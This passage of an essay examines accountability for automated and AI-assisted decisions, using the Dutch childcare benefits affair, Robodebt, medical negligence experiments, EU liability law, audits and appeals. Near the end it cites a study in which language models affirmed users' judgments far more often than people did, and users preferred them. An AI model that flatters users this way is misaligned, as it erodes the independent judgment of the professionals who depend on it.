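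People made many of the most damaging decisions without the model. An anti-fraud team stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency. Officials also read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's allowance over small mistakes, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Parliament had passed the law, ministers had pressed for a hard line on fraud, and the highest administrative court upheld the strict reading until October 2019. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but managers set her advice aside.

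In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee called the childcare benefits affair an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but the fine was paid with public money and went back to the state. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation of at least €30,000, many of them after waiting for years.

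### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. The welfare department spread each person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year, then compared it with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost his job and correctly reported no income while he claimed benefits. The averaging would give him A$1,000 in every fortnight, so he would seem to have hidden income the whole time he was on benefits.

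Compliance officers had previously checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. The online phase, which began in 2016, involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", according to the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). BTW Media notes that staff were more involved in the earlier and later versions. The EDPS's account of staff who failed to review notices properly can apply only to those versions, because for much of the scheme there was no reviewer to blame.

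The people who approved the scheme are easier to identify. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that in early 2015 the Department of Social Services told the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, that the law would have to change. That February the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned the law might have to change, and he agreed that work on a proposal should go ahead. The Royal Commission found that the proposal that later went to Cabinet was misleading, partly because it did not disclose the averaging.

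Outside review failed to stop the Robodebt scheme. Tribunal members ruled against income averaging in many individual cases, but the department kept using it until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. By then the department had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports. Mothers told the Royal Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

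The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings in March 2026. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and the other misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. NACC did not refer them for prosecution because the admissible evidence was too weak for a criminal trial. Morrison was among the four people it cleared of corruption, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

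Elish's idea only partly fits these two affairs, because front-line staff did not take most of the blame. For years it fell on parents and welfare recipients, who had to prove that they owed nothing.

### When a patient sues the doctor

In a negligence claim, a court normally asks whether the doctor did what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. Following an AI's advice is no defence if a competent doctor would have seen that it was wrong. Rejecting advice that turns out to be right is not necessarily negligent if the doctor had good medical grounds. In 2019 Price and two other lawyers pointed out in *JAMA* that this makes it safest for doctors to use AI only to confirm standard care. A doctor who follows unusual advice takes a legal risk even when the AI is better than standard care. If using AI becomes standard, ignoring it could be negligent.

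In an experiment published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how potential jurors judge physicians who receive advice from AI. They asked 2,000 American adults to assess a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect physicians.

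Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient, meaning they thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

| Missed condition | No AI | AI missed it too | AI flagged it | AI flagged it, and participants knew half of its flags were false |
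|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56 | 50 | 73 | 49 |
| Lung cancer | 65 | 64 | 79 | 73 |

A radiologist who missed a problem looked much worse if the AI had found it, and got no clear protection if the AI had missed it too. Information about false flags clearly helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case, but the difference in the lung cancer case could be due to chance. A hospital that measures its system's error rates may therefore also be protecting its doctors in court.

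The experiment did not cover radiologists who act on a false flag. If patients rarely sue over an unnecessary scan, the safest course for a radiologist is to accept every flag, even if half are wrong. In a later experiment by the same group, about three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with slightly over half when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may therefore help a doctor's defence, even if it does not improve accuracy.

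All these participants read a short description and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, many claims settle before trial, and most countries do not use juries for such cases. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how blame shifts between situations than of a doctor's chance of losing.

### When a patient sues the developer

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Charlotte Tschider argues that existing liability law makes it hard to hold AI developers responsible for the harm their products cause, partly because their contracts limit what they owe. Tschider would shift liability from the people in the loop to those outside it who make the design and safety choices.

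The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for patients harmed by AI to claim compensation from the developer. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient will have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the system was defective or that the defect caused the harm if the claim is plausible and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A developer cannot pay the patient less because a doctor also missed the error, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital.

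The directive has large gaps. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a system that is wrong in 5% of cases may still meet that standard. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not have helped the Dutch parents or Robodebt's victims recover their money. It also does not normally apply to a hospital that only uses the system.

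A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue anyone whose fault contributed to harm from an AI's output, including organisations that use AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have done little for patients whose doctor had the final say, because it excluded cases in which an AI only advised the person who made the decision. The Commission argued that tracing harm to a human act is no harder in these cases than when no AI is involved. The experiments on anchoring cast doubt on that, because a doctor who has read the AI's answer first may not know how much it influenced her decision.

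### Which arrangements have evidence behind them

Nobody has run a trial that compares ways of assigning responsibility for AI-assisted decisions, so most of the evidence comes from related fields.

There is a good argument for making the deploying organisation answer for errors. The hospital chooses the system, the interface and the number of cases per doctor, and it can afford to test all three. Liability would also give it a reason to fix the incentives of a doctor who bears 5% of the loss from an error but all the effort of checking. But there is little evidence that the threat of being sued improves care. Most of the 37 studies that Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed in 2020 found no link between the risk of malpractice liability and the quality of care. Those studies mainly concern claims over doctors' own mistakes, so they may not predict how a hospital would respond to liability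 for an AI system. The EU's new duties for developers are too recent to have produced results.

Incident reports help people learn how a particular check failed, but an organisation that waits for them will hear about few of its errors. US government inspectors found in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients.

The most direct evidence is for independent audits. In 2018 researchers published an audit showing that three companies' face-analysis software often misjudged the sex of dark-skinned women. When Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested new versions that August, error rates for these women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had left out had error rates of 23% and 31%. Nobody had measured those two before, so the comparison is imperfect, but public exposure is a likely reason for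 the improvement. Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud findings after a review.

An auditor also needs the power to get truthful answers, as the Ombudsman's experience with Robodebt shows. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended creating a body to audit automated decisions and publishing algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The government said it would consider setting up such a body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

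No study shows that keeping records alone reduces errors, but audits and appeals depend on records. Researchers could examine how hotline workers in Allegheny County handled faulty scores only because the county had kept both the scores and the decisions. For the man with the swollen calf, a useful record would include the version of the system, its output, the documents the doctor opened, and any judgment she made before seeing the output. It should also show who set her workload, so that an investigator has evidence about her managers as well as about her.

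Appeals correct errors only for people who file them. In 2022, patients appealed about 10% of the treatment requests that private Medicare plans had refused, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least partly, according to the health research group KFF. Not all of those refusals involved AI, and people probably appealed the least justified ones. Still, the figures suggest that many wrong refusals stand because nobody contests them. According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, Robodebt letters did not explain how the department had arrived at the debt. Recipients could therefore hardly tell whether it was wrong. European law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that the law gives no guidance on how good the later review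 must be.

An appeal also has to reach someone who can change the system. The Royal Commission recommended that the welfare agency identify tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior officials. An office could add a fixed rule, such as reviewing every similar decision after five appeals succeed on the same ground.

### Oversight as a set of relationships

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends less on the match between one person and one machine than on relationships among people, including those that professionals who use the system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect. On this view, a doctor's expertise develops as she argues with colleagues, and a machine that gives confident answers gives her less reason to ask them. Banks cites a study in which leading language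 models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so.

Nobody has yet tested whether stronger relationships raise the detection rate, but both public failures fit the argument. In each country, somebody inside government saw the legal problem early but could not get the people in charge to act. The Royal Commission therefore recommended genuine consultation with front-line staff on new programmes and a process for managers to respond to their feedback.

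Spreading oversight among many people can also leave nobody answerable. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight often has to be distributed, but say that organisations must explicitly allocate each task. A hospital could make the doctor answer for reading the documents on her screen, a department head for giving her time to read them, and a named executive for the decision to keep using the system. If a doctor reports that the system keeps ignoring nurses' notes, the executive should have to reply in writing by a set date, so that an inquiry can later see who knew about the problem and what they did.
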